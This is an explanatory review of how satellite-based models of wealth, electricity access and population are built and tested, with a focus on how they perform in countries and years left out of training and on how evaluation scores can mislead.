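# How well satellite-based models of poverty, electricity and population work in unfamiliar regions

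## How satellite models estimate wealth, electricity and population, and why they err in a new region

Satellite-based models use images of the Earth's surface to estimate the average wealth of an area's households, the likelihood that they use electric light, or the number of people who live there. Researchers fit a model to places where a household survey or census has already collected this information, then run it over every inhabited grid square of a country or continent. Governments and aid agencies want the resulting maps because surveys are expensive and reach few places. *Micro-Estimates of Wealth for all Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2021) reports that Nigeria and Togo both used its wealth estimates to direct social payments to poor people.

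Jean, Burke and colleagues (2016) began the field in its present form with *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty*. Their model explained up to 75% of the variation in local living standards across five African countries. Because few villages had been surveyed, they first trained a network to predict night-time brightness from daytime satellite images, then used what it had learned to estimate the survey values.

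Ten years on, *Poverty Mapping* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, still lists transfer from one region to another as an unsolved problem. In machine learning, a distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Ground truth, meaning measurements such as surveys, censuses and meter readings, could expose the resulting errors, but a place that needs a satellite estimate usually has little of it.

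### From a surveyed village to a finished map

The model in *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being* (Yeh, Perez and colleagues, 2020) is a useful example because later tests have reused its data. Its ground truth comes from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a programme of household interviews in low- and middle-income countries. The researchers used answers from more than 500,000 households in 19,669 villages and urban neighbourhoods across 23 African countries. They averaged the answers within each village or neighbourhood, where interviewers had typically visited about 26 homes.

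Next they matched each village to a Landsat satellite image 6.72 km on a side, centred on the village's published coordinates, and to a night-time image of the same area. The images have to be large because the DHS protects the people it interviews by moving its coordinates at random, by up to 2 km in towns and 10 km in the countryside, so some villages lie outside their own image. By adding more noise to the coordinates and extrapolating backwards, Yeh and colleagues estimated that perfect coordinates would add about seven percentage points to the share of variation the model explains.

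A convolutional neural network passes an image through many layers of small filters and outputs a single number, its estimate of wealth. Training repeatedly adjusts the filters to reduce the squared difference between this estimate and the surveyed wealth across all the villages. Nobody specifies which features matter. When Yeh and colleagues visualised the trained network, they found filters that responded to urban areas, farmland, water and desert.

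When an image does not determine a village's wealth, the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average wealth of the training villages that look like it. That average depends on which countries supplied the training data. Predicting averages also pulls estimates towards the middle, an effect known as shrinkage.

In the last step, the model fills in the places nobody surveyed. Chi and colleagues divided all 135 low- and middle-income countries into 19.1 million populated squares, each 2.4 km wide, and estimated the wealth of each from surveys in 56 countries. The model had no local wealth data for the other 79. It combines satellite image features with data on roads, terrain, mobile-phone towers and Facebook users' devices, and a version that used satellite images alone did less well. The model returns a value for every square, even one that bears little resemblance to a surveyed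 village. Chi and colleagues attached a margin of uncertainty to each estimate, and found larger errors far from the areas that the DHS covers.

### What the wealth, electricity and population maps measure

Wealth maps usually estimate an asset wealth index, a score based on what a household owns and how its home is built. They rarely estimate income. Yeh and colleagues used the number of rooms, electricity, floor quality, water supply, toilet, and ownership of a phone, radio, television, car and motorbike. Principal component analysis combines the answers into one score, choosing the weights that spread households as far apart as possible. The score has no natural unit. In this case, the average household scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. *Strengths and limitations of relative wealth indices derived from big data*, a study of Indonesia, points out that the Relative Wealth Index of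 Chi and colleagues can only compare areas within one country.

An image can show roads, the density and layout of buildings, farmland and lights, but not a radio or how wealth is divided among the households of one village. Layout seems to matter a lot. *Towards Explaining Satellite Based Poverty Predictions with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) found that shuffling an image's pixels, which keeps every colour but destroys every shape, ruined the prediction, while greying out all but one cluster of colours did little harm. Assets also differ from day-to-day poverty, and better images cannot remove that difference. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) found that in Sri Lanka an asset index computed directly from the census identified only 17 of the 25 districts that were poorest by consumption, so a model that reproduced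 the index perfectly would miss the other eight.

Electricity maps use satellite images taken at night and need no household survey for training. The High Resolution Electricity Access project, which the University of Michigan runs with the World Bank and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, uses images from thousands of nights. As Brian Min, who leads the work at Michigan, describes it, a statistical model uses land without buildings to estimate how bright the ground should look on a given night without electric light. A settlement brighter than that counts as having electricity that night, and the project averages the nights of a year into a score. UNDP's *Electricity Access Estimate 2018 1km* presents the result as a likelihood between 0 and 1 that a settlement has electricity, which is different from the share of its homes with a connection. Light is evidence that people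 use electricity, and some people with a connection cannot use it. The University of Michigan's *More than one billion people worldwide live in energy poverty* (2024) includes such people among the 1.18 billion in 115 countries it describes as living in energy poverty. An error in estimating the natural background brightness of an unfamiliar landscape would pass directly into the result.

Gridded population maps estimate how many people live in each small square of a territory. Computer-vision software can find and outline buildings in satellite images, but population counts have to come from other data. One method divides a district's census total among the squares according to their buildings. Where no usable census exists, teams carry out a microcensus, counting everyone in a sample of small areas, and a model uses the relation between buildings and people in those areas to estimate the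 population elsewhere. A square with 200 homes holds 1,000 people at five per home and 1,400 at seven, but looks the same in an image. An image also cannot show whether a house is empty.

Errors in population estimates can cause errors in wealth maps. *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* (Smythe and Blumenstock, 2022) calculates a district's wealth by averaging the estimated wealth of its squares, weighted by their estimated populations. Suppose a district has 900 people in a square with wealth 0 and 100 in a square with wealth 1. Its average wealth is 0.1. If the population map puts 500 people in each square, the calculated average is 0.5, even though both wealth estimates are correct.

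### Three kinds of shift

The most obvious kind is a change in how the images look. Yeh and colleagues had this problem within their own dataset, because no single satellite recorded night lights for all the years they needed. They combined an older sensor, whose readings have no physical unit, with a newer, sharper one that measures radiance, so an unchanged street would produce two different numbers. To handle this, they gave the network a separate input for each sensor. Geography can also change how the images look, even with the same satellite, as when a network trained on villages among green fields is applied to a village on bare sand or under forest.

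A model can also fail because the mix of rich and poor differs in the new region. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, reports that average asset wealth in its 23 African countries ranged from −0.4 to +0.8, a wide gap on a scale with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose villages that look the same in satellite images are either poor (−1) or comfortable (+1). If 80% of them are poor in the training countries, the best guess for each is −0.6. In a new country where half are poor, the best guess would be 0, so the old model would underestimate their wealth by 0.6 on average, even though the images have not changed.

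The third possibility is that the same feature means something different in a new region. Roofs are the standard example. According to Privacy International's *Satellite images of rooftops provide poverty indicators*, volunteers working with the charity GiveDirectly in Kenya and Uganda wrote software in 2014 that sorted village roofs into iron and thatch, because villages with more iron roofs were relatively better off. Koh and colleagues note that elsewhere a metal roof may mark the poorer households, but they did not measure this. Roofs may also matter little to the models. *Towards Explaining Satellite Based Poverty Predictions with Convolutional Neural Networks* found little sign that roofing material drove the predictions, perhaps because a roof is barely visible at 10 metres per pixel. A better documented case is southern Nigeria, where oil fields burn off gas and are bright at night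 but not wealthy. A model that had learned from cities that bright places are wealthy would overestimate wealth there. The combined model of Yeh and colleagues avoided this error because the daytime image allowed it to discount the flares.

This distinction matters because some of the three are easier to detect than others. An analyst can tell from the images alone that a new region looks unlike the training images, but someone has to go there and ask people to find out whether a metal roof or a bright light means something different. A test in a new country usually measures the combined effect of all three, so a bad score rarely shows which one caused the errors.

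### Why a random test flatters the model

Researchers usually check a model by setting aside a random fifth of the data, training on the rest, and scoring the predictions on the part set aside. For villages, this overstates how well the model will work in a new region, because neighbouring villages share a climate, a road and a market, and tend to be about equally rich. Koh and colleagues found that the difference in wealth between two villages shrinks as they get closer. After a random split, nearly every test village has a close neighbour in the training data, sometimes inside the same image. In an extreme case described by Chi and colleagues, a single town covers two adjacent squares, one used for training and the other for testing. A flexible model can score well by learning to recognise the town and repeat its wealth, which doesn't help it predict wealth in another country.

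The remedy is to keep whole areas out of training. Chi and colleagues prefer to pick a random point in a country, train on the squares nearest to it and test on the farthest ones. They also tested each country with a model trained on the other 55. The share of variation explained ranged from 56% to 70% across their test designs, and this first test gave the lowest figure. *A Generalizable and Accessible Approach to Machine Learning with Global Satellite Imagery* (2020) divided the United States into a checkerboard, training on the black squares and testing on the white. When the squares were four degrees wide, or roughly 440 km from north to south, performance fell by 19% for income, 33% for road length and 35% for house prices. Wider squares made little further difference.

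A study of Sri Lanka shows how much a model's measured accuracy can depend on the size of the area held out for testing. Algama and colleagues used phone records and satellite data to rank 13,985 small administrative divisions by poverty, then measured what share of the poorest quarter the model found when it selected a quarter of all divisions. It found 87.0% with a random split and 82.9% when they held out whole districts. When they held out one province at a time, the share ranged from 94.4% in the Western Province, around the capital, to 46.1% in the Northern Province, where the civil war was fought. Picking at random would find 25%. The researchers did not establish why the model did so badly in the north. They also could not rule out that the image-processing part of the model had been trained on labels from the held-out areas, which would make even these figures too high.

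*Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML* (2023) warns that testing a model on held-out areas can understate its performance when the map is meant to fill gaps between surveyed points. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) argues that a test is fair when the test points lie about as far from the training points as the places where the map will be used. A random split comes close to this if surveys are scattered evenly over a country, and in the paper's simulations of that case, spatial tests greatly exaggerated the error. If surveys are clustered, a random split understates the error. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) reports results from both random and spatial tests and treats them as bounds on the true performance.

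When a model will be used in an unfamiliar region, that purpose mostly settles the dispute over how to test it. The map will be used far from any training point, so the test locations should also be far from the training data, and holding out a whole country is the closest available imitation. *Global poverty estimation using private and public sector big data sources* varies the difficulty by training the model on data from inside the country, from the rest of its continent, from other continents only, or from all other countries together. Years can be held out too. In *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) train on a country's surveys from other years and test on the target year, which imitates the situation of a government whose last survey is out of date. Researchers call such a test zero-shot if the model gets no training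 data from the new place or year.

Testing a model on a country held out of training may still overstate how well it works in unfamiliar regions. Chi and colleagues found that models do best in countries that border the one they were trained in, and a held-out country's neighbours are often in the training set. Tests also have a selection effect that no design can remove, since they must leave out countries that have never had a survey, perhaps because of war or a weak statistical office.

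### Right order, wrong level

Two similar-looking scores dominate the literature, and they can disagree completely. R² compares the model's squared errors with the errors of someone who gives every village the true average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances of the true values from their average)

The other score, r², is the square of the correlation between predicted and true values. It measures how closely the points follow a straight line, whichever line that is. Consider four villages and a model that makes the poor ones look better off than they are:

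| Village | True wealth | Predicted wealth | Qualifies for aid (true wealth below 2.5) | Receives aid (predicted wealth below 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.5 | yes | no |
| B | 2 | 3 | yes | no |
| C | 3 | 3.5 | no | no |
| D | 4 | 4 | no | no |

The predictions lie exactly on a line (half the true value, plus 2), so r² is 1, a perfect score. The errors are 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, and their squares add up to 3.5. The true values average 2.5, and their squared distances from that average add up to 5. R² is therefore 1 − 3.5/5, or 0.30. A programme that helps every village with a predicted wealth below 2.5 would help none of them, though A and B qualify. R² can also fall below zero. Predictions of 4, 5, 6 and 7 would still have an r² of 1, but an R² of −6.2.

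The model ranks the villages correctly but is poorly calibrated, meaning that its predicted levels don't match the true ones. A programme for the poorest half of the villages would still correctly choose A and B. The errors matter when a programme uses a fixed poverty line, or when someone compares two countries whose levels are off by different amounts. Wrong levels are also easier to correct than a wrong ranking. Here, surveying just two villages would reveal the linear relation between predicted and true values, and subtracting 2 from each prediction and doubling the result would restore all four true values. This method cannot correct a wrong ranking, and real errors in level are messier and take more villages to correct.

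Zheng and colleagues report both scores for this reason. When they tested their model in African countries outside its training data, r² stayed above 0.65, but the overall level of the predictions was wrong. Comparing papers requires knowing which score each one uses. The 70% that Yeh and colleagues report for held-out countries is an r² averaged over countries, which does not show whether the predictions for a whole country are too high or too low. A high r² may also come largely from telling towns from countryside, which is easy. Koh and colleagues therefore compute the correlation separately for urban and rural places and report the lower one.

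Two types of error matter for a programme that hands out money. Exclusion error is the share of people who should receive aid but are missed. Inclusion error is the share of recipients who should not have received it. In the example, exclusion error is 100%, and inclusion error is undefined because there are no recipients. Raising the line to 3.6 would bring in A, B and C, which would reduce exclusion error to zero but make inclusion error one in three. When a programme selects as many areas as qualify, the two errors are equal, because each wrongly chosen area takes the place of a missed one. In Sri Lanka, finding about 83% of the poorest quarter of divisions therefore means that about 17% of the poorest divisions are missed and about 17% of the chosen ones do not qualify. These are shares of areas, so they do not count poor families in better-off divisions, who are missed even if the map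 is right about the division.

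## Wealth maps tested on countries left out of training

Researchers usually compare new wealth models with the one Yeh and colleagues tested in 2020. The team divided 23 African countries into five groups of about 3,900 villages each. They trained the network on three groups, used the fourth to choose its settings and decide when to stop training, and scored it on the fifth, rotating the groups until they had scored every country. Before scoring a country, they also refitted the network's last layer, which turns image features into a wealth estimate, on data from the other 22. The model therefore had no wealth data from the country being tested.

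In the average held-out country, the predictions explained 70% of the variation in wealth between villages. No country scored below 50%, and many scored above 80%. The figure was 67% when all villages were pooled and 83% for district averages, where errors in single villages partly cancel out. Some of the remaining error comes from the surveys. In eight countries where both the DHS and the model could be checked against a census, the DHS matched the census only slightly better than the satellite estimates did. In a simulated aid programme for the poorer half of villages, decisions based on the model were right for 81% of villages, compared with 62% for a model that used only average brightness at night and 50% for random choice.

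### Why the pooled score is so much higher

The model's r² was 0.32 both among urban neighbourhoods alone and among rural villages alone. The pooled score is about twice as high because towns are much richer than the countryside on average, and it is easy to tell a town from a village in a satellite image.

Suppose the gap between town and countryside makes up half of all the variation in wealth. A model that could only tell town from countryside would score 0.50. If it could also explain 32% of the variation within each group, it would score 0.50 + 0.32 × 0.50 = 0.66, close to the 0.67 that Yeh and colleagues report. The one-half is an assumption for illustration, but it shows how a respectable score can come mostly from telling town from countryside, which is the easy part of the task. Two other results in the paper support this. A much simpler method, which averaged the wealth of places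 with similar night lights, did nearly as well as the neural network. The network was also better at separating rich places from poor ones than at separating the poor from the nearly poor.

An aid programme that works only in rural areas gets no benefit from a model's ability to tell urban areas from rural ones, so 0.32 is the more useful number for it. Later models have improved on this. A 2023 model combined satellite images with Facebook advertising data, OpenStreetMap and climate records. When tested on countries outside its training data, it explained 43% of the variation in wealth within urban areas and 49% within rural ones, compared with 64% overall.

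Koh and colleagues turned the same villages into a public benchmark called PovertyMap, scored by the lower of the urban and rural correlations. To measure how much of the error came from the countries being unfamiliar rather than hard to predict, they trained one model without any data from the test countries and another on a mixture that included some villages from them. They then scored both on test-country villages that neither had trained on. The model with some local data reached a correlation of 0.60, and the model without it reached 0.45. Squaring these correlations shows that, in the worse-scoring group, the first model explained about 36% of the variation and the second about 20%.

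The usual score, the correlation pooled across all villages, misses most of this loss. When Koh and colleagues compared new villages in the training countries with villages in held-out countries, the pooled correlation fell by only 0.04, while the correlation in the worse group fell by 0.12. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), which uses the same benchmark to test a statistical method, reports a similarly small drop in the pooled correlation, from 0.868 in familiar countries to 0.830 across ten held-out ones.

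Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods designed to make models more robust to distribution shift. CORAL penalises a network when its internal features are distributed differently in different parts of the training data. IRM favours features for which the same final formula works best everywhere. Group DRO concentrates training on the part of the data with the largest errors. They scored 0.44, 0.43 and 0.39, against 0.45 for ordinary training. This is not very surprising, since all three change how the model learns from the training countries without adding information about the new one.

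### From one image to thirty years of images

*Time Series of Satellite Imagery Improve Deep Learning Estimates of Neighborhood-Level Poverty* (2023), by Pettersson, Kakooei and colleagues, kept the network of Yeh and colleagues but gave it ten images of each surveyed location, one for every three years from 1990 to 2019. The network turned each image into a list of features. An added layer, a recurrent network called an LSTM, linked the ten lists so that the estimate for one period could draw on all the others. The earlier images could help because a village that has spread along a new road over twenty years may be richer than one that looks the same today but has not grown.

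The ten-image model was trained on 57,195 villages and neighbourhoods in 36 African countries, and it reached an r² of 0.72 in held-out countries. Yeh and colleagues reported 0.70 with the older single-image design, but they used different data. On the larger dataset, that design scored 12 points lower than the ten-image model, at about 0.60. So the images from other years helped considerably, and the older model's score depended quite a lot on which countries and years were in the test.

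The result applies less directly to current maps because the ten images cover the whole period, so a model estimating wealth in 2005 could also use images from 2015. Later images are not available for a map of the present. Pettersson and colleagues did not report how much of the gain came from later images rather than earlier ones, although a version with five images did only slightly worse than the version with ten.

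### Tempov

The newest model in this line is Tempov, which Zheng and colleagues described in April 2026. Survey data on wealth is scarce in this field, while satellite images are almost unlimited. The team had usable wealth data for only 42,993 surveyed villages in 34 African countries, so they first trained the network on images alone and then added the survey data.

The first stage, called pretraining, used no wealth data. It used three million pairs of Landsat images of about 250,000 settlements around the world, dated between 2001 and 2022. Each pair shows the same place in two seasons of the same year. Two copies of the network, known as the teacher and the student, each received one image from a pair, and training adjusted the student until its output matched the teacher's. The teacher's settings are a running average of the student's past settings. The student can match the teacher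 only if its output depends on features that stay the same across seasons, such as roads and buildings, rather than on those that change, such as whether fields are green or dry.

In the second stage they fitted the network to the surveys. They froze the pretrained weights and trained only a small set of added ones (low-rank adaptation), because retraining the whole network on so few villages could lead it to memorise them. The model estimates both wealth and the uncertainty of that estimate, and villages with high uncertainty count for less in training, which reduces the effect of survey noise such as the shifted coordinates. Unlike the models above, Tempov does not use night lights.

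Zheng and colleagues tested the model in five ways, which correspond to five situations a government might be in:

| Test | Survey data used for training | Situation it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Out of country | Other countries only | No local survey at all |
| In country, out of year | Same country, other years | Only an outdated local survey |
| In country, in year | Same country, including part of the target year | A new survey that left gaps |
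| All countries, out of year | Other countries, plus same country in other years | An outdated survey, with help from abroad |
| All countries, in year | Other countries, plus same country including part of the target year | A new survey with gaps, with help from abroad |

Trained on all the data, Tempov reached an R² of 0.63 and an r² of 0.68. Training on the country's own surveys alone gave 0.64 and 0.68, so data from abroad added nothing, on average, for a country that already had a recent survey. In the out-of-country test, r² was only slightly lower, at more than 0.65. The overall level was wrong, but Zheng and colleagues don't quantify this error in their text and show the out-of-country R² only in a chart. Local surveys apparently help mainly by correcting the level and do little to improve the ranking of villages.

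The r² of 0.68 is inflated in the same way as the older scores because it counts towns and villages together. Zheng and colleagues trained the final map on 34 countries and then extended it to the whole continent, including countries such as Sudan, Somalia and Libya that supplied no surveys. For those countries, the out-of-country result applies instead of the headline R² of 0.63. A later section covers the team's tests of Tempov on later years in countries it had already been trained on.

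### A ranking or a poverty rate

A ministry that wants to fund the poorest fifth of its districts only needs to rank them, and the out-of-country results suggest that a model without local data can get much of the ranking right. The ministry should still check how well the model ranks rural districts against each other, because the pooled score does not measure this.

A planner who wants to know what share of villages are below a fixed poverty line needs accurate wealth levels as well as an accurate ranking. Suppose village wealth follows a bell curve and half of all villages lie below the line. A model that ranks every village perfectly but places each one 0.3 standard deviations too high would put 38% of villages below the line instead of 50%.

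For Sierra Leone, the 2023 model mentioned above had an r² of 0.70 but an R² of 0.21, because it consistently overestimated the country's wealth. A government that used those estimates to apply for aid based on its poverty rate would understate its need, though the same estimates would be quite good for choosing between its districts. Even a correct estimate of average assets would not give an official poverty rate, which is the share of people whose consumption is below a set line.

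### Meta's Relative Wealth Index

The Relative Wealth Index avoids the problem of estimating each country's overall wealth level by measuring wealth only relative to the rest of the country. Chi, Fang and colleagues trained the model on data from 66,819 villages in 56 countries and published the final version in 2022 as *Microestimates of wealth for all low- and middle-income countries*. For every input, they subtracted the country's average and divided by its standard deviation, so a road density of 1 means one standard deviation above the national average in both Chad and Mexico. They did this partly because the DHS wealth index, which the model was trained to predict, is also calculated separately for each country. As a result, the map cannot be used to compare wealth between countries.

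The model uses 112 inputs for each 2.4 km square. A hundred of them are extracted from satellite images by a network that Facebook had trained to predict the hashtags on 3.5 billion public Instagram photos. The other 12 include rainfall, night lights, population and the number of Wi-Fi access points, as well as the road, terrain and phone data already mentioned. Five of the ten most important inputs describe connectivity and come from the phones of Facebook users, who may not represent everyone. That could be a weakness in a country where few people use Facebook, though the paper does not test this.

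When Chi and colleagues left out one country at a time, the model explained somewhat less of the variation than the 67% that Yeh and colleagues had reported. They think this is because 56 countries spread over several continents are less alike than 23 in Africa. They also compared the finished map with data that had played no part in training:

| Check | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Censuses in 15 countries | 979 census areas, pooled | 72% of variation explained |
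| Censuses in 15 countries | Areas within each country, on average | 86% explained |
| Togo, government survey, 2018–19 | 2.4 km squares | 76% explained |
| Togo, government survey, 2018–19 | Cantons | 84% explained |
| Nigeria, government survey, 2019 | 2.4 km squares | 50% explained |
| Nigeria, government survey, 2019 | Local government areas | 71% explained |
| Kenya, GiveDirectly survey, 2018 | Squares within three small regions | Correlation of 0.41 to 0.78 |

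These are good results, but Togo and Nigeria had DHS surveys in the training data, so the checks there test how well the map fills gaps in a surveyed country. They are weaker evidence of the map's accuracy in the 79 countries that had no survey in the training data.

In Nigeria, planners without a wealth map could use the latest DHS, which reached only 1,218 of the country's 8,808 wards. When Chi and colleagues simulated aid for the poorest quarter of households, targeting by map square had an accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for targeting by DHS state averages. But giving each unsurveyed ward the average wealth of the nearest surveyed one had an accuracy of 0.83. A simple method can therefore match or beat the model in a country with a recent survey. The map is most useful where no such survey exists, but its accuracy is also hardest to check there.

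Part of a check by other researchers in Indonesia comes close to testing the map in unfamiliar regions, because the 2002 DHS used to train it there missed some regions. *Strengths and limitations of relative wealth indices derived from big data* compared the map with an asset index built from Indonesia's 2020 national socioeconomic survey, which covers 513 cities and regencies (the districts below the provinces). The rank correlation was 0.75 overall and 0.70 in the regions that the 2002 survey had missed. The researchers then simulated a programme for the poorest 14% of the population and found that using the map instead of the survey gave an exclusion error of 32.82%, meaning it missed about a third of the intended recipients. The error can be this large despite a rank correlation of 0.75 because such a programme depends on ranking the very poorest places correctly.

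The error estimates that Chi and colleagues attached to the squares are a poor guide to which squares are wrong. The second model that produced them, which predicts the size of the error from features of each location, explained only 9% of the variation in the errors. The public version of the wealth data, on Meta's *Relative Wealth Index* page, covers nearly 100 countries, compared with 135 in the paper.

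### Which countries can share a model

Mapping wealth in a country with no survey means choosing which other countries' data to use. Chi and colleagues found that models transfer better between neighbours and between countries with similar measurable characteristics. For a thesis at TU Wien in Vienna, *Strategic Transferability in Poverty Map Inference*, Gaebel (2025) trained a separate model in each of six African countries and ran it in the other five. The models used night lights, population maps, phone towers and OpenStreetMap data. The table shows the typical size of the errors (the root mean squared error), divided by the standard deviation of wealth in the country where the model is used. An error of 1 is no better than giving every village the national average.

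| Used in | Trained in Sierra Leone | Liberia | Rwanda | Uganda | Gabon | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 1.56 | 2.53 |
| Liberia | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 1.74 | 2.92 |
| Rwanda | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 1.63 | 2.66 |
| Uganda | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 1.78 | 2.71 |
| Gabon | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 0.41 | 1.53 |
| South Africa | 2.10 | 2.34 | 2.01 | 2.30 | 1.24 | 0.74 |

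A model trained in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Rwanda or Uganda can be used in the other three countries with a moderate loss of accuracy. The best foreign model for Uganda has an error of 0.63, equivalent to an R² of about 0.60, while Uganda's own model has an R² of 0.78. For Gabon and South Africa, no single foreign model is more accurate than using the national average as the prediction. South Africa's model performs worst of all in other countries, with an error of 2.92 in Liberia, equivalent to an R² of about −7.5.

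Poor ranking alone cannot explain an error that large. If the predictions had the right average and spread, the error could not exceed 2 even if the model ranked every village in reverse order. So the South African model must be getting Liberia's average or spread badly wrong, probably because South Africa is much richer. Gaebel notes that the four countries whose models work well in one another have similar wealth distributions, that South Africa's barely overlaps with theirs, and that Gabon's lies in between.

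Geographic distance matters less here than one might expect. The best foreign model for Sierra Leone came from Uganda, on the other side of the continent, rather than neighbouring Liberia, although the difference was small. Gaebel tested 19 measures of similarity between countries to see which would have predicted the errors. The most useful was the Jones Country Similarity Index, which combines demographics, culture, politics, infrastructure and geography. Its correlation with how well models transferred was 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the difference in GDP per person, but it identified the best source country for only two of the six countries. With so few countries and so many measures, some would correlate well by chance, and much of the correlation may reflect the gap between the four poorer countries and the other two.

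Combining several source countries lowered the error in some cases and raised it in others. For Gabon, the error fell from 1.08 with the best single country to 0.77 with all five, probably because the pool then included villages both poorer and richer than most of Gabon's. For South Africa, it rose from 1.24 to 1.77 because every country added after Gabon brought in more data from places much poorer than South Africa.

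The 2023 model covers many more countries, 59 in all, and training on similar data usually worked better than training on more data. Training only on a country's own surveys gave the best result in 34 countries. Data from the rest of the continent was best in 12, data from all other countries in 11, and data from other continents in only 2. Countries that did better with foreign data tended to have fewer surveyed villages, with a median of 341 compared with 520 for the others.

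Local survey data can make foreign data unnecessary, but the amount needed varies a lot by country. Gaebel trained local models on more and more surveyed villages until they beat the best model trained abroad. This took about 100 villages, or 2,500 to 3,000 household interviews, in Sierra Leone and Uganda. In Liberia and Rwanda it took about 350, almost every village in the dataset.

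## Tracking ten years of change in Malawi and Mozambique

A wealth map can also become inaccurate in the country it was made for as years pass since the last survey. According to the World Bank's *Atlas of Global Development* (2026), the data behind budgets and regulations in many economies are years out of date. A government in that position might want to use satellite images to estimate how wealthy each area is now and which areas have gained or lost wealth since the last survey, though the changes are much harder to estimate.

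### Why change is harder to predict than wealth

A village that was rich ten years ago is usually still fairly rich. A model can therefore score well on a later year's data by learning which places were already rich, without detecting any change.

*Limitations of Non-Traditional Data* (Schmidt-Ott and Kis-Katos, 2024) used World Bank surveys that return to the same households in Ethiopia, Malawi, Nigeria, Tanzania and Uganda, covering 2,128 villages and neighbourhoods between 2007 and 2021. The study split each village's wealth into its average over all visits and its deviation from that average in each year, then trained a separate model for each part. The best models explained 52% of the variation in average wealth between villages, but less than 4% of the variation over time. Combining the two parts gave a respectable overall score of 49%, but that score is almost no guide to how well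 the models track change.

The overall score barely drops because changes over time make up only about 5% of the total variation in wealth. When wealth is scaled so that all observations together have a standard deviation of 1, a village's wealth typically differed from its own average by 0.22, and the square of 0.22 is about 0.05. A model that gave every village its exact long-run average in every year would score about 0.95 without detecting any change.

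Survey noise also makes change harder to predict. Yeh and colleagues found that the average change in their villages was only 0.08 standard deviations. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that true changes vary between villages with a standard deviation of 0.1, households within a village vary with a standard deviation of 0.75, and each survey visits 26 homes. The average of 26 homes then has a typical error of 0.75 ÷ √26, or about 0.15. Subtracting one survey from the other adds the variances of both errors, so the measured change has a variance of 0.01 + 0.0225 + 0.0225 = 0.055, of which only 0.01 comes from true change. Even a model that predicted every true change perfectly would explain just 18% of the variance in measured change. Yeh and colleagues concluded from a simulation that any model would struggle to do much better than theirs, which explained 15% to 17%.

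### Two full censuses of the same places

A census removes most of this noise because it covers every household in every area each time. Zheng and colleagues obtained the full censuses of Malawi from 2008 and 2018 and of Mozambique from 2007 and 2017. They calculated an asset index for each enumeration area, the small area census-takers use as a unit, and compared the same places ten years apart. They tested Tempov, their pretrained satellite model, against eight others, including the network design of Yeh and colleagues.

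They also checked how well the old census predicted the new one without a model. The R² was 0.42 in Malawi and −0.71 in Mozambique. In Malawi, the old map was still more accurate than giving every area the new national average. In Mozambique, its squared errors were 1.71 times as large as those of the average. A ministry there that used the 2007 map to estimate wealth in 2017 would have done better to use the national average everywhere, provided it had a recent national survey to calculate it from.

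The old map could still be useful for ranking areas. If every area in Mozambique had gained 1.31 standard deviations, the R² would be about −0.71 (1 minus 1.31²), but the 2007 ranking would still be perfect. The R² could also be the same if some areas had become richer and others poorer, but then the ranking would be wrong. Zheng and colleagues don't report how much of each kind of change occurred. A ministry would need to know, because a new national average would correct the map in the first case but not in the second.

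### Predicting the change

Trained on census data from both years, Tempov explained 87% of the variation in Malawi's wealth in 2008 and 85% in 2018. In Mozambique it explained 74% in 2007 and 73% in 2017. It explained 69% of the variation in how wealth changed between the two censuses in Malawi, and 46% in Mozambique. The other models did much worse at predicting change than at predicting wealth in a single year, and several scored close to zero on change.

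Zheng and colleagues credit the pretraining on pairs of images from different seasons. This is sensible, because if the season affects wealth estimates, the difference between two years' estimates can include a change that never happened. But the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seasonal pairs.

The 69% and 46% are results for a country that already has two complete censuses, and so has few gaps to fill. The model learned from wealth measured in both years elsewhere in the same country and filled in only the areas left out.

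### An old census and a small new sample

Governments are more likely to have one old census and little else. To test Tempov under these conditions, Zheng and colleagues trained it on only the older census and ran it on images taken ten years later. It kept much of its accuracy in this zero-shot test and matched or beat several other models trained with 5% of the new census, although the paper shows the exact scores only in charts. Tempov did worse when it was first trained on Malawi's 2016 household survey, which covers far fewer places than a census. Adding 5% of the target year's census data restored most of the lost accuracy.

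Training on older surveys can make predictions worse when there are no new labels. *KidSat* (2024), a benchmark for estimating child poverty from satellite images, tested models on predicting 2020–2022 from earlier surveys. This was harder than predicting places with no survey. Networks adjusted to the older surveys did worse than the same networks with their original features, apparently because they had fitted the past too closely. Tempov's training adjusts far fewer weights, which may make it less prone to this problem, but a small sample of labels from the current year is a fairly cheap safeguard.

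The 5% sample is better data than a government would have, because it comes from census areas where officials counted every household, whereas a real survey interviews a few homes in each place. In a more realistic experiment, Zheng and colleagues started with the 2008 Malawi census, added varying amounts of the 2016 household survey, and predicted wealth in 2018. Tempov did about as well with 10% of the survey (144 locations with matching images) as the rival pretrained models did with all of it. The old census helped most when survey data were scarce, and helped less once at least half of the survey was available.

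Zheng and colleagues conclude that this could cut the cost of survey collection by a factor of ten. That is true if the goal is to match the rival models. But Tempov kept improving with more survey data, so a government that needs the best available map still has a reason to pay for the other 90% of the data.

They also ran the test backwards, which is useful for a government that wants to know how wealth has changed but has no good record of where it started. They trained Tempov on the recent census and 5% of the older one, then reconstructed the earlier wealth of every area:

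| Training data | Malawi, earlier wealth | Mozambique, earlier wealth | Malawi, change | Mozambique, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both censuses | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Recent census and 5% of the older one | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

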